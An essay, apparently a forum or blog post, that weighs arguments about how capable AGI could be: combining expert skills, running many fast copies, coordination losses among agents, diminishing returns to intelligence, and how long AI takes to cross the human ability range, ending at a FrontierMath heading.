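In *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low*, Expertium gave five examples of people whose abilities look like magic. Commenters on the post supplied most of the rest of an argument that goes like this:

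1. Some people can do things that look impossible to almost everyone else.
2. Machines could, in principle, have any ability that a human has.
3. One system could have many of these abilities at once.
4. Its owner could run many copies of it, and run them faster than people think.
5. So an AGI would be at least as capable as a large number of exceptional people working together.

The combined abilities of many people set a much higher lower bound on the abilities of AGI than any savant does. This bound doesn't assume that the AI has any talent no human has ever had.

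### Where the feats came from

One of the five examples is Wiltshire, whose window counts nobody seems to have checked. Another is Trevor Rainbolt, who plays GeoGuessr, a game of working out where street photographs were taken. In an eight-minute video he identifies Indonesia from a picture of plain blue sky and Jordan from its pavement. A commenter pointed out that the video is a selection of highlights, that Rainbolt credits deliberate practice, and that dozens of players are better than he is, though he is very good at instant guesses. Selection alone can produce many clips like these. Someone who makes 5,000 guesses a year, with a 1% chance each time of an astonishing hit, will have about 50 to choose from.

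The chess champion Magnus Carlsen has played ten people at once while blindfolded, and can memorise a position in two seconds. A commenter replied that any strong player has to picture positions many moves ahead, so blindfold chess uses a skill that good players already have. Expertium also concedes that the memorised position came from a famous game. That matters because the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon found in 1973 that a chess master remembered positions from real games far better than weaker players did, but lost that advantage when the pieces were placed at random. Faloon's memory was selective in the same way.

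The other two examples are weaker. According to Expertium, Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán ran a drug empire from prison. A commenter quoted an account in which his brother Arturo ran it, while associates brought in suitcases of cash for bribes. Expertium answered that dealing with a complicated network full of enemies is a form of intelligence. That is fair, but Guzmán already had the network and the money. Chris Voss, an FBI negotiator, talked two armed bank robbers into surrendering, using only a telephone. Another commenter pointed out that surrender is often the sensible choice for robbers surrounded by police, since violence could get them killed or lengthen their sentences. Getting frightened, armed men to see this surely took skill, but to know how much, we would have to compare Voss's record with those of other negotiators in similar sieges.

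Tracing a feat to practice probably strengthens it as evidence about AI, though some commenters thought the opposite. Practice means learning from a large number of examples, which is how today's AI systems acquire their skills too. Training can't supply advantages like a loyal brother and suitcases of cash, so Guzmán should come off the list and Voss counts for less than he seems to. Premise 1 is still true, but Expertium could have supported it better with a list of great mathematicians and engineers.

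### One system with many skills

Premise 2 follows from the earlier assumption that a computer could in principle simulate whatever a brain does. One commenter thought this nearly settled the matter, because either there is some specific human ability that AI can never achieve, or AI can become "insanely powerful". The commenter suggested imagining a superhero who can copy the abilities of anyone he sees and use them all at the same time.

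Another commenter objected that this assumes most of the conclusion, and asked whether any very smart human had ever acquired several of these abilities at once. The argument does have a gap, because each human ability could be within reach of some machine without any single machine having them all.

Software can easily close part of this gap. A programmer can put a chess program, a calendar calculator and a face recogniser on one computer. But somebody still has to choose which program to use, and putting them on one computer does not help with a problem that needs two skills at the same moment. A polymath is valuable largely because he notices that a problem in one subject has a solution in another. Premise 3 is much more interesting if it means combining abilities in this way.

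People rarely have several world-class skills, and the most obvious reason is time. If an elite skill takes 10,000 hours, someone who practises 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, needs five years for each. A 45-year career has room for nine, with no time left to keep up the earlier ones. This limit hardly applies to machines, because a developer can use thousands of chips to train a system on many subjects at once, and every copy of the system then has the skills it learned.

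Another possible reason is that abilities compete for space in the brain. But Carlsen and Rainbolt have no disability comparable to those of savants, which suggests that a great gift doesn't have to displace something else, even though savants may give that impression. People who do well on one kind of mental test also tend to do well on others, which we would not expect if abilities were competing for space.

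Machines do have a version of the space problem. Training a neural network on a new task can damage what it learned before. Developers can reduce the damage by mixing old and new material or by building a bigger network, but a bigger network usually takes more computing power to run, so the same hardware can run fewer copies. Premises 3 and 4 therefore conflict to some extent. Many recent models reduce this conflict by using only part of the network for each word.

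The breadth of language models, AI systems trained on enormous amounts of text, is the best evidence for premise 3. One model can draft a contract in Portuguese, find a fault in a database and explain a blood test. In 2025 Expertium wrote that such models had at least above-average knowledge in many domains but no "magical" abilities yet, and called an AI with more than one magical ability a straightforward extrapolation. A year later, OpenAI tried a single internal model on all the open Millennium Prize Problems, and it solved one. These famous problems come from quite different parts of mathematics, and no human mathematician is an expert in all of them.

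Still, a system can know about many subjects without being exceptional at all of them. Even optimists expect some specialisation. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagines groups of copies of an AI model with extra training for particular tasks.

### How many copies, and how fast

Copying is the part of the argument with no human equivalent. It takes decades to produce a second expert, but only minutes to load a trained model onto more chips. The number of copies is roughly

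copies = available computing power / computing power per copy

*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI could generate about 19 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day with GPT-5, a 2025 model. A person thinking at 380 words a minute would use about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so 19 trillion tokens would be equivalent to 80 million "digital workers". But a machine's token may accomplish less than a person's. On a set of software tasks, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens to do what takes a person an hour, which reduces the estimate to between 2.4 million and 24 million workers.

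Epoch AI combined the two methods and arrived at a central estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million. For comparison, the largest employer in the world has 2.1 million staff. A more traditional method, dividing OpenAI's computing power by a guess at that of a human brain, gives only about 100,000 workers. These estimates apply only to tasks that GPT-5 could do.

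Older guesses were also large. *Counting AGIs* quotes the researcher Tom Davidson, who suggested 30 million copies of GPT-6, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who suggested perhaps 100 million human-equivalents once AGI arrives. The number of copies depends on what each one costs to run, and the first system to match top experts may be expensive. Current models do better on hard problems when they think for longer, so their owners may have to choose between running a few very good copies and many ordinary ones.

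Running copies faster multiplies the number of people whose work they can do. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagines millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed. AI already read and wrote at roughly that speed then, taking a couple of seconds to read a page and perhaps 20 to write one. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed. Machines can also work all 168 hours of the week, while people typically work 40. A million copies working at 50 times human speed for 4.2 times the hours would do the work of 210 million people, before any losses.

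One worker at 50 times normal speed is more useful than 50 copies of that worker at normal speed. The fast worker can do anything the copies can do by dividing up the job, and can also finish a long chain of steps 50 times sooner. The copies often can't do that, because each step has to wait for the one before it.

### What a team loses

A fuller version of the sum is

output = copies × speed × hours × (1 − share lost to coordination)

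In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out how much a job speeds up when several processors share it. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) adapts his formula to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps largely by themselves:

S = 1 / ((1 − F) + F / (N · E))

How much faster a group of agents is than a single agent depends on the number of agents, the share of the work they can do in parallel, and how efficiently someone organises them. If they can do 80% of the work in parallel and the efficiency is 80%, four agents are 2.2 times as fast as one and 16 agents are 3.8 times as fast. Even a million agents would be less than five times as fast, because a fifth of the work can't be done in parallel. With perfect organisation, 10,000 agents can be 5,000 times as fast as one only if that share is no more than about one part in 10,000.

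Agents also spend time talking to each other. *Avalon-M1* (2026) has a simple model of this, in which every link between two agents takes up a fixed share of their time. If that share is 1% and everyone talks to everyone, the team gets the most done with about 50 members, who together do the work of about 25. With 101 members, talking takes up all their time. If the agents form a hierarchy and talk only to those directly above and below them, they lose about 2% of their time on average, whatever the size of the team. But agents who rarely communicate are more likely to duplicate each other's work.

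Experiments with real agents show losses of this kind. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, giving each team the same total computing power as the single agent. On financial analysis, which divides neatly into parts, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. Teams also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time.

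This experiment used a fixed computing budget, so it didn't test the main advantage of copies, which is that one can pay for more of them. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) varied the size of the team. At first, each agent became more efficient as the team grew, but larger teams brought diminishing returns.

### A hundred years in 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether the equations allow a smoothly moving fluid to reach infinite speed in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents proved that they do, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents started.

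If 10,000 agents run for 88 hours, they work 880,000 agent-hours, which is about 100 years of continuous running, or 440 working years of about 2,000 hours each. This total is probably too high even as a count of hours, let alone as a measure of the mathematics done. OpenAI moved agents over from other problems only after a group of nearly 100 had settled a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. That took about 50 hours, so if the Euler group started on the first day, the full 10,000 worked together for less than 40 hours.

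Other ways of counting give very different answers. OpenAI's agents produced about 130 billion tokens to solve the problem. We can convert these to human time using Epoch AI's two rates for GPT-5, although the agents used a newer model.

| Way of counting | Working years |
|---|---|
| 10,000 agents for all 88 hours | 440 |
| 10,000 agents for the last 38 hours only | 190 |
| 130 billion tokens, at the speed of human thought | about 2,200 |
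| 130 billion tokens, at GPT-5's rate on software tasks | 65 to 650 |
| One agent for 88 hours, at 10 to 100 times human speed | 0.4 to 4.4 |

The last row shows most clearly how this differed from 100 years of work by one mathematician, who could build each year's ideas on those of the year before. The agents had 88 hours, so even at 100 times human speed, no line of thought could have been longer than about four and a half working years. The other agents added breadth by trying different approaches, most of which presumably failed. Breadth is especially useful in mathematics because only one attempt has to succeed, and a computer can check whether it has.

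The agents also had help. OpenAI started the project after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems, which gave it useful information about where to look. Its researchers gave the agents the Euler result and passed ideas between groups. One researcher, Dan Roberts, described this work to The New York Times, in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, as "like a bumble bee cross-pollinating across different groups".

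The agents' proof also relied heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The two mathematicians had shown how to stack infinitely many well-behaved flows to produce infinite speed, but the force they used was not smooth. The agents' main task was to make it smooth. A mathematician working alone would have started with the same papers, but the 100 years do not include the time it took people to write them.

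The number of agents isn't a good measure of how hard a problem is, either. In November two mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, proved that infinite speeds can occur with no outside force. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) reports that they used AI heavily and followed a route that experts had thought might work.

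The September result is still remarkable. The agents took four days to solve a problem that no mathematician had solved in 90 years. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put the cost at several million dollars, or a few dollars per agent-hour. The run is strong evidence that a large team of agents can solve a problem that people could not, but weak evidence about how many people the team was equivalent to.

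### When more intelligence stops helping

Mathematics is close to the best case for copies, because it needs no laboratory, factory or patients. Premise 5 is about capability in general, and its first problem is that many astonishing feats aren't very useful. A commenter on Expertium's post noted that machines can already stand in for Wiltshire and Carlsen, and that having both abilities would not make anyone "god emperor". The commenter is right about those two abilities, but combining the skills of a chemist, a programmer and a good manager would be much more useful, and the argument doesn't require the skills to be odd ones.

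A more serious problem is that results usually depend on more than ability. In Amodei's example, an air force needs both planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots won't help once it is out of planes. Borrowing from economics, he proposes asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much better a result would get if the people or machines working on it were a bit smarter. He lists five things that can limit what intelligence achieves: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, laws and other human constraints, and the laws of physics.

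Amodei thinks the returns to intelligence in biology are high. A small number of scientists make most of the big discoveries, and often make several, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries could also have come much sooner. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. So he guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, and fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one, because some experiments have to follow others, and AI can't speed up the cells and animals they involve.

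We can write the time a project takes as

time = (rounds of experiment × length of each round) + thinking time

Suppose developing a drug takes six rounds of experiments, each lasting six months, plus two years of thought. Unlimited intelligence could remove the two years of thought, but the experiments would still take three years. Shortening the project further would require fewer rounds or a faster kind of experiment.

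The economist Ioana Marinescu and the neuroscientist Konrad Kording made a similar argument about the whole economy. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, treat output Y as a combination of physical production P and intelligence I:

Y = (a·P^ρ + (1 − a)·I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here a is the weight on physical production, and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. For example, if a = ½, ρ = −1 and P stays at 1, raising intelligence from 1 to 10 raises output from 1 to about 1.8. When intelligence reaches 100, output is 1.98, and it never reaches 2. With these values the formula is the same as Amdahl's, and physical production is the part of the job that extra agents cannot speed up. If ρ is between 0 and 1, however, output grows without limit as intelligence does. Kording and Marinescu suggest that much of the disagreement between economists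 and AI experts is about the value of ρ.

Kording and Marinescu prefer the version with a limit, and cite evidence that people with higher IQs are not proportionately more successful and that research yields less as the number of researchers grows. This is reasonable evidence about adding more human intelligence, but all of it comes from within the human range. The limit applies only while P stays fixed, and an advanced AI could design better robots and factories. That would take time, and Kording and Marinescu expect physical capital to grow much more slowly than AI. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* likewise forecasts that physical research will have advanced proportionally less than digital research by the end of the decade.

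In *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, a discussion on LessWrong, Amodei's critics argue that he underestimates the returns to intelligence. They point out that people differ enormously in ability although every human brain runs on about 20 watts, and infer that returns start to diminish only far above the human level. One commenter added that the known laws of physics would fit on a postcard, so experiments are mostly a way to avoid long calculations. Another replied that you can't work out what a dog is from those laws, so even a superintelligence would have to go and look.

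A critic in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* also complains that Amodei gives no reason for AI to stay only slightly above the best humans for 5 to 10 years. Amodei does address this in a footnote, where he says he expects AI to help build better AI but thinks diminishing returns to intelligence will make this matter less than people imagine. That won't persuade anyone who doubts that the returns diminish so soon.

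Both sides could accept the formula for the length of a project. They disagree about how many rounds of experiment a much smarter scientist would need, and nobody has good evidence about that. CRISPR gives the critics some support, because for much of those 25 years biologists were held up by the lack of an idea. But turning the idea into a treatment also took a great many experiments.

AI research provides some early data. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such figures because the tasks hardest to automate become the bottleneck, and it did not conclude that research was going four times as fast. People also had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

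Computing power is a bottleneck too. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* points out that copies of an AI researcher use chips that could run experiments instead. If the number of experiments limits progress and the AI's ideas are no better than those of the best human researcher, it is best to run no copies and use the chips for experiments.

### Companies and states

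Some commenters on Expertium's post thought that companies and states were already something like what premise 5 describes. These organisations pool the abilities of thousands or millions of people and can hire for any skill they lack.

Organisations show that a group can do what none of its members could do alone. About 400,000 people worked on the Apollo programme at its peak, and none of them could have reached the Moon alone. Even if a team of AI copies could only match a well-run organisation of the same size, that would set a high lower bound on the abilities of AGI. But an organisation's capability does not grow in proportion to its size. A company with 100,000 engineers does not have ideas 100,000 times better than those of one engineer, and large companies regularly lose to small ones.

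An AI organisation would avoid some of these problems. A commenter pointed out that companies cannot copy their staff or run them faster than human speed, and often manage projects badly because their employees have conflicting incentives. A company that hired Elon Musk would get at most 16 hours a day from him, but an AI with his skills could run as a thousand copies. New copies would also be fully trained from the start, while a new employee can take months to become useful.

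Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, more so than a varied group of people. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60% chance of being right. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all always make the same errors, the majority is right only 60% of the time, no more often than one person. Copies of a model fall between these extremes, because each run involves some randomness and the copies can start with different instructions. The risk of shared mistakes is probably one reason OpenAI encouraged its groups of agents to explore a variety of approaches.

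In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with the help of several strong young players. The crowd played far better than most of its members could have alone, but Kasparov won in 62 moves. A team of 50,000 copies of Kasparov might not have played much better than one, since they would mostly have voted for the same moves.

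## Measuring AI on the scale of human ability

How much a large team of AI copies could do depends heavily on how good each copy is. People usually describe an AI's ability by comparing it to a schoolchild, a graduate or a genius. Forecasters ask how long a machine that matches an average person will take to match the best person. Their answer depends on the width of the human range, the span of performance at a task from an untrained or average person to the best in the world.

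Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the range of human intelligence is very narrow. His 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model* draws two scales of intelligence. The everyday one runs from the "village idiot" at the bottom to Einstein at the top. The other puts a mouse, a chimp, the village idiot and Einstein near the left-hand end, with the two humans almost touching, and continues far to the right. Both men have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and Yudkowsky credits Einstein with only minor genetic "engine tweaks". He adds that a chimp couldn't tell the two men apart. When he showed the diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said it seemed wrong and that Einstein "should be way off on the right".

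Scott Alexander turned the diagram into a forecast in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). Suppose AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and of a chimp in 2030. If Yudkowsky's scale is right, it might reach the level of an average person on 1 January 2040 and of Einstein on 2 January. The argument behind this has three steps:

1. The brains of the least and most able people are almost identical in design.
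2. So it takes very little design work to get from one to the other.
3. So soon after developers build an AI as able as the least able people, they will build one as able as Einstein.

The first step is fairly safe and fits Yudkowsky's argument that nobody is born with complicated mental machinery that everyone else lacks. Most of the problems are in the second step.

### Broken rocket cars

In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts rejects the second step with an analogy. In a yard full of rocket cars that look much alike, some can do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. If a slow one has a broken fuel tank, a mechanic can fix it in an afternoon, because it already contains nearly all the design work of a fast one. That doesn't mean an inventor whose first car has just reached two miles an hour is close to building a fast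 one. The inventor may have two centuries of work left.

Human brains may vary for a similar reason. Every generation brings new harmful mutations, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so some people's brains will always work less well than others'. That would be true whether a better brain was easy or hard to design, so the spread of human ability is weak evidence about how hard it is to design one. Grace's extreme example is a dead person's brain, which looks much like a living one. AI became more capable than a dead brain years ago, but nobody took this as a sign that it would soon surpass living people. A commenter objected that a dead brain lacks the electrical activity that matters. Grace replied that the example was meant to show that brains can look alike and still differ in important ways.

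The same commenter wondered whether an AI might also have a good design but perform poorly because of fixable faults. Grace thought it would be strange for developers to leave such easy gains unused, but they have done so at least once. In 2022, researchers at Google found that a large language model solved 18% of a set of school maths problems when they showed it examples with only the answers, and 57%, without any retraining, when the examples included the working. A few gains like that could quickly take an AI across a good part of the human range, though developers can make each one only once.

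There is also direct evidence that the range of human ability is wide. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a 1957 study by the physicist William Shockley, who found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored nothing and somebody scored 100. These gaps appeared among people who were already good enough to work in a laboratory or enter a difficult contest. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, a forum post, argues that the median practitioner of many skills is much closer to a complete beginner than Yudkowsky's diagram suggests.

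A wide range of results can come from a narrow range of abilities. Shockley suggested that publishing a paper takes about eight abilities, and that their effects multiply. Someone who is 50% better at each would then publish 1.5⁸, or about 25, times as many papers. So people could differ little in their brains, as Yudkowsky says, and still differ enormously in what they achieve, as Hofstadter says.

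### What the step from chimp to human can support

Yudkowsky's diagram also requires the step from chimp to human to be much larger than the differences among humans. This is hard to check because nobody has a good unit for measuring either.

Alexander tried the encephalisation quotient, which compares the size of an animal's brain with the size expected for its body. Mice score 0.5, chimps 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from mouse to chimp is larger than the step from chimp to human if we compare ratios (a factor of five against three), but smaller if we compare differences (2 points against 5). We can't determine from the data which comparison to use.

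Brain volume doesn't help either. In a sample of 46 men, it ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, while chimps have between 275 and 500. Alexander concluded that the spread among the men was about as large as the gap between the smallest of their brains and a chimp's. This slightly overstates the spread, which is 450 cubic centimetres, while the gap is at least 550. Brain volume is also only weakly related to how well people do on intelligence tests.

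Alexander offers another possibility, that humans are to intelligence what whales are to size. Most of the variation in size among animals is among whales. If most of the variation in intelligence is likewise among humans, a steadily improving machine would spend most of its time within the human range. The idea is coherent, but Alexander's main reason for it is that he can't think of a better explanation for why machines have taken so long to cross that range.

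Brain size is only one difference between humans and chimps. Humans also have language and a culture that accumulates across generations. A LessWrong user called DragonGod started a long discussion about which of these differences mattered, and participants disagreed. One thought that chimps learn in much the same way as humans, and that humans surpassed them by cooperating more, which let them build up knowledge. Another thought that humans were only slightly better than apes at language and abstract reasoning, but that this was enough for humans to dominate apes completely.

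DragonGod argued that humans had crossed a threshold and become "universal" learners, who can understand anything given enough time and something to write on. On this view, there is no higher kind of mind. An AI might solve in a week a problem that would take people centuries, but it would not solve any that people never could. One commenter asked at what IQ a person becomes universal, suggesting 70, 80 and 90. If there is no sharp line, universality comes in degrees, and some other mind could have more of it than we do. Another commenter asked what would have stopped a chimp from making the same argument when comparing itself with an ant.

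Over six or seven million years, our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size, and the lineage went from using simple tools to landing on the Moon. So a change in brains that seems fairly small can accompany a huge change in what a species can do. We can't use this history to estimate what another tripling would bring, because nobody has separated the brain's contribution from those of language and culture. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they start with much of that culture. If culture accounts for most of the human advantage, AI already has much of that benefit, and forecasters shouldn't count it again as a future gain.

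### How long machines took to cross the human range

More directly, AI Impacts also looked up when machines first performed like human beginners and when they first matched the best humans.

| Task | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957, a program with a rating of about 800 | 2006, Rybka 1.2 passes the best human ratings | 49 |
| Draughts | about 1956, Arthur Samuel's program beats novices | 1994, Chinook takes the world title | about 38 |
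| Go | before 1987 | 2017, AlphaGo beats the top-ranked player | over 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998, simple programs beat new players | 2018, AlphaStar beats a strong professional | about 20 |
| Labelling ImageNet photographs | 2012, AlexNet beats untrained people | 2015, a Microsoft network beats a trained person | 3 |

Some of these dates are uncertain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes its start date from an unsourced graph. The end date is more certain, because Rybka's rating of 2902 was higher than the human record of 2882, which Magnus Carlsen set eight years later. Deep Blue had beaten Garry Kasparov in 1997, but one match does not prove that a machine is the stronger player overall. For draughts, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) relies mostly on Wikipedia and reports several contradictions there.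 Chinook won the title without beating the champion, Marion Tinsley, who withdrew because of cancer after six draws.

Even with generous margins for error, the history of board games counts against the third step of the argument. Programs spent decades within the range of human ability, getting a little better each year. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace 2020) reports that Go programs had been better than beginners since at least 1987. Alexander had once cited Go as a case of sudden progress, because no program had beaten a professional in an even game as late as September 2015, and six months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Those six months covered only the climb from the bottom of professional play to nearly the top.

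AI took only three years to cross the human range at labelling photographs, partly because the people it was compared with were not very good at it. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and a contestant has five guesses at what each one shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) used five people as its "beginners". They got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. The "trained human" was one person who had practised on a few hundred pictures and got 94.9%. Nobody spends their childhood practising photograph labelling the way future grandmasters practise chess, so these figures probably cover only a small part of what the human range would be if people cared about the task.

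The time AI takes to cross the human range also depends on the cut-offs used. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project inspired by AI Impacts, used the same practised person as its standard for average performance. It defined a beginner as someone who made twice as many errors and a superhuman system as one that made half as many. By those definitions, AI went from beginner level in 2013 to superhuman level in 2017. The project also found that the crossing took 18 years in limit Texas hold 'em, a form of poker, but it counted from the point when programs were already better than average. Researchers had tested poker programs almost entirely against professionals, so there was little evidence about weaker play.

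The start and end points for StarCraft both have problems. Korzekwa (2020) starts with programs for the original game, but AlphaStar played its sequel, StarCraft II. AlphaStar was also not clearly better than the best humans. In 2019 it ranked in the top 0.15% of about 90,000 players on the European servers, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, so more than 100 people may have been as good or better.

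Other differences come from the methods. Early chess programs mostly looked ahead through possible moves. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking d moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, means considering about 35^d positions. A standard shortcut reduces this to roughly 6^d at best. If computers double in speed every two years, they become six times faster in about five years, which lets the program look one more move ahead. So exponential progress in hardware produced slow, steady progress in chess. AlexNet, by contrast, learned from examples, and within a year or two better networks could learn more from the same pictures.

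Researchers also had far more computing power by 2012. From 1957 to 2006, a doubling every two years would have made computers about 24 million times more powerful for the same money. Since about 2010, AI developers have increased the computing power used in their largest training runs by four or five times a year, partly by spending more. At that rate, it grows 24-million-fold in about 11 years. This is a good reason to expect general-purpose AI to take less time than chess programs did to cross the human range, though more than a day.

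### People and models on one axis

The games each have an obvious measure of success, but a general-purpose model needs many tests. Epoch AI combines scores from a large number of benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, into its Epoch Capabilities Index. The method, which Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* describes, gives each model a single ability and each benchmark a single difficulty. In its basic form,

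expected score = σ(a · (C − D))

where C is the model's ability, D the benchmark's difficulty, and a how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

The resulting number has no obvious meaning, so General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* added people to the scale. The lab collected published human scores, sorted the people into groups, and treated each group as another model.

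| Group | Ability | When the best models matched it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | no date given |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

Skilled generalists are people with an advanced education in some other subject. The dates come from a straight line through the scores of the best models, which had been gaining about 0.8 points a year. On this evidence, AI will take a little under five years to get from the level of the average person to that of the best, one tenth of the time it took in chess.

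The forecast's 95% interval, May 2027 to March 2028, leaves out uncertainty about where top performers belong on the scale, which is the weakest part of the forecast. The lab had only two scores for them. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90% on a set of hard school-competition problems, and the other score came from the top player on a test of working out where photographs were taken. Several models had passed 90% on the mathematics problems by 2025, so the figure of 4.53 probably owes more to the geography player. The predicted date for AI matching the best human minds therefore seems to depend largely on one person's skill at locating photographs, which is an odd basis for it.

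The lab also had to remove eight of its 38 benchmarks, including ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and WinoGrande, a test of common sense. Most people find these easy, but models did poorly on them, so the method assigned them a high difficulty and gave a high ability score to anyone who did well. For example, if a common-sense test has a difficulty of 3, with a equal to 1, and ordinary people get 84% right, their estimated ability is about 4.7, which is higher than the lab's figure for top performers. Skilled generalists, by contrast, scored 22% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four possible answers, where guessing would get 25%. With all 38 benchmarks included, the method rated the average human above the domain expert.

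The lab tried to fix this by assuming that experts would get full marks wherever average people scored over 90%. This put most of the expert groups back above the average human, but the average human's ability still looked too high because no average people had taken the hard tests. Leaving out the eight benchmarks gives a sensible order but removes many of the tasks on which people had the biggest advantage. The remaining scale is based mostly on technical and scientific questions with definite answers. One reader objected that average humans, generalists and experts are all still employable. The lab agreed that matching an expert on these tests does not mean being able to do the expert's job.

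### Four axes

With a single axis, whoever has the higher ability must have the higher expected score on every benchmark. No choice of numbers can produce a model that beats people at chemistry questions and loses to them at puzzles. At the end of August 2026 the lab completed a version with four axes, using item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for analysing exams. Its formula for test-taker i on benchmark b is

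expected score = g_b + (1 − g_b) · σ(w_b1·s_i1 + w_b2·s_i2 + w_b3·s_i3 + w_b4·s_i4 − d_b)

Here s_i1 to s_i4 are the test-taker's four skills, and w_b1 to w_b4 are positive weights for how much the benchmark depends on each skill. The benchmark's difficulty is d_b, and g_b is the score from pure guessing, which is 0.25 for questions with four options. Actual scores vary around the expected score, and the method estimates the amount of variation separately for each benchmark.

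In a made-up example with only two skills, a model has 2.5 for science and 0.5 for puzzles, while a person has 0.5 for science and 2 for puzzles. A four-option science exam has a weight of 1.5 on science, a weight of 0.2 on puzzles, and a difficulty of 2. For the model, the sum inside σ is 1.5 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 − 2 = 1.85, so σ is 0.86 and the expected score is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.86, or about 90%. The person's expected score is 47%. On a puzzle test of the same difficulty, with the two weights swapped and no chance of guessing right, the person's expected score is 75% and the model's is 32%.

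The four skills did not have names in advance. The lab named them after the benchmarks that depended on them most.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models at the end of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI | above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | long programming and computer tasks | about level with skilled generalists |
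| Legacy question answering | older quizzes and reading tests | unknown, since no recent model has taken them |

If recent trends continue, models will match domain experts on fluid intelligence by spring 2027 and top performers by mid-2028, and they will outperform a committee of experts on agentic tasks by mid-2027. On the science axis, even 2023 models outscored the human groups, which suggests that these tests mainly reward knowing many facts. On one chemistry test, people with a PhD in chemistry scored 43%, while the best model scored 81%.

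These results depend on a lot of guesswork, because the lab had scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, or about six scores per test-taker on average. Many different sets of skills and weights fit those scores equally well, so the lab had to add assumptions to get a single set of axes. It required domain experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists at every skill, and it favored solutions in which each new model in a family was better than the last. The first assumption is reasonable for most people, though someone like Kim Peek would violate it. Because that assumption is part of the input, we can't treat the ranking of human groups as a discovery.

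The formula also lets a strong skill make up for a weak one, which isn't possible in many jobs. A surgeon with shaky hands can't compensate by knowing more anatomy. The lab tried a version in which a test-taker needs all the skills at once, but the calculations never converged.

Even with all the assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups much lower on the agentic axis than the other six did, which would mean that models were about to pass all of the groups. Those four runs also placed people somewhat higher on fluid intelligence, so that the best models were still below the average human. Both sets of placements fit the scores equally well. The lab treated the six runs as its main result, but the six-to-four split doesn't mean that this result has a 60% probability of being right.

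### FrontierMath

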